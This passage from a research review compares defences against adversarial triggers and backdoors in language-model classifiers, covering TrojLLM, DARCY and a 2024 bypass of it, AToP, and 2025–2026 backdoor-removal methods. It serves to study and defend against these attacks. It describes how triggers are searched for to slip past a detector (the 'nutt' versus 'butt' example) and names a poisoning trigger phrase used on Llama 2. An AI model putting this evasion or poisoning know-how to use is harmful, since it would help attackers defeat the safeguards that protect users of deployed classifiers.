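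Much of the drop in attack success came from the searched prompts. On SST-2, masking alone lowered TrojLLM's success rate from 91.9% to 85.3%, and adding a prompt optimised for accuracy on masked reviews lowered it to 47.3%. A search can therefore make a prompt more robust when its objective rewards robustness, which AutoPrompt's does not. But Lou and colleagues do not describe an attack that searches for new triggers against the new prompts, so some of the improvement may have occurred because the triggers were fitted to the old prompt.

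Adversarial training was weaker in this comparison, lowering TrojLLM's success rate only to 80.7% and barely helping against TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' film-review experiments, 20 rounds of generating new triggers and retraining raised accuracy under attack only to between 11% and 23%, well below the result after 100 rounds.

### Traps and backdoor removal

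A defender can also plant weaknesses in a classifier for an attacker's search to find. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) describes such a defence, DARCY, which uses a detector to flag inputs that exploit the planted weaknesses. It caught up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean texts in most cases. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) responded with a search for triggers that look like ordinary inputs to the detector. In its example, DARCY detects the trigger "nutt" from the original search but misses "butt" from the new one, although both turn a positive prediction negative.

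AToP may incidentally avoid such traps, because its attacker searches the public pre-trained model and never sees the weaknesses that the builder added to the classifier. DARCY would then work only if its detector could recognise triggers that its traps had not attracted.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 targets backdoors. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) tests its defence and six earlier ones, including ONION, on BERT. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses gradients and attention to flag suspicious texts and find their most influential words. It then changes or inserts one or two characters in those words instead of deleting the words. This could also work on AToP, because a misspelt "Replay" becomes different tokens. However, the defence might also misspell words that rightly decide a review's label, since those are influential too.

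*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) presents a defense for chat-style models that have been trained on poisoned instructions. The defense still worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 when the trigger was the ordinary phrase "As my personal assistant,", which a filter for rare words would probably miss. The defended model's accuracy on normal tasks stayed within 1.4 points of a clean model's 57.8%. The defense may do nothing against AToP, because it removes a planted response, and AToP's triggers work on models that nobody has poisoned.
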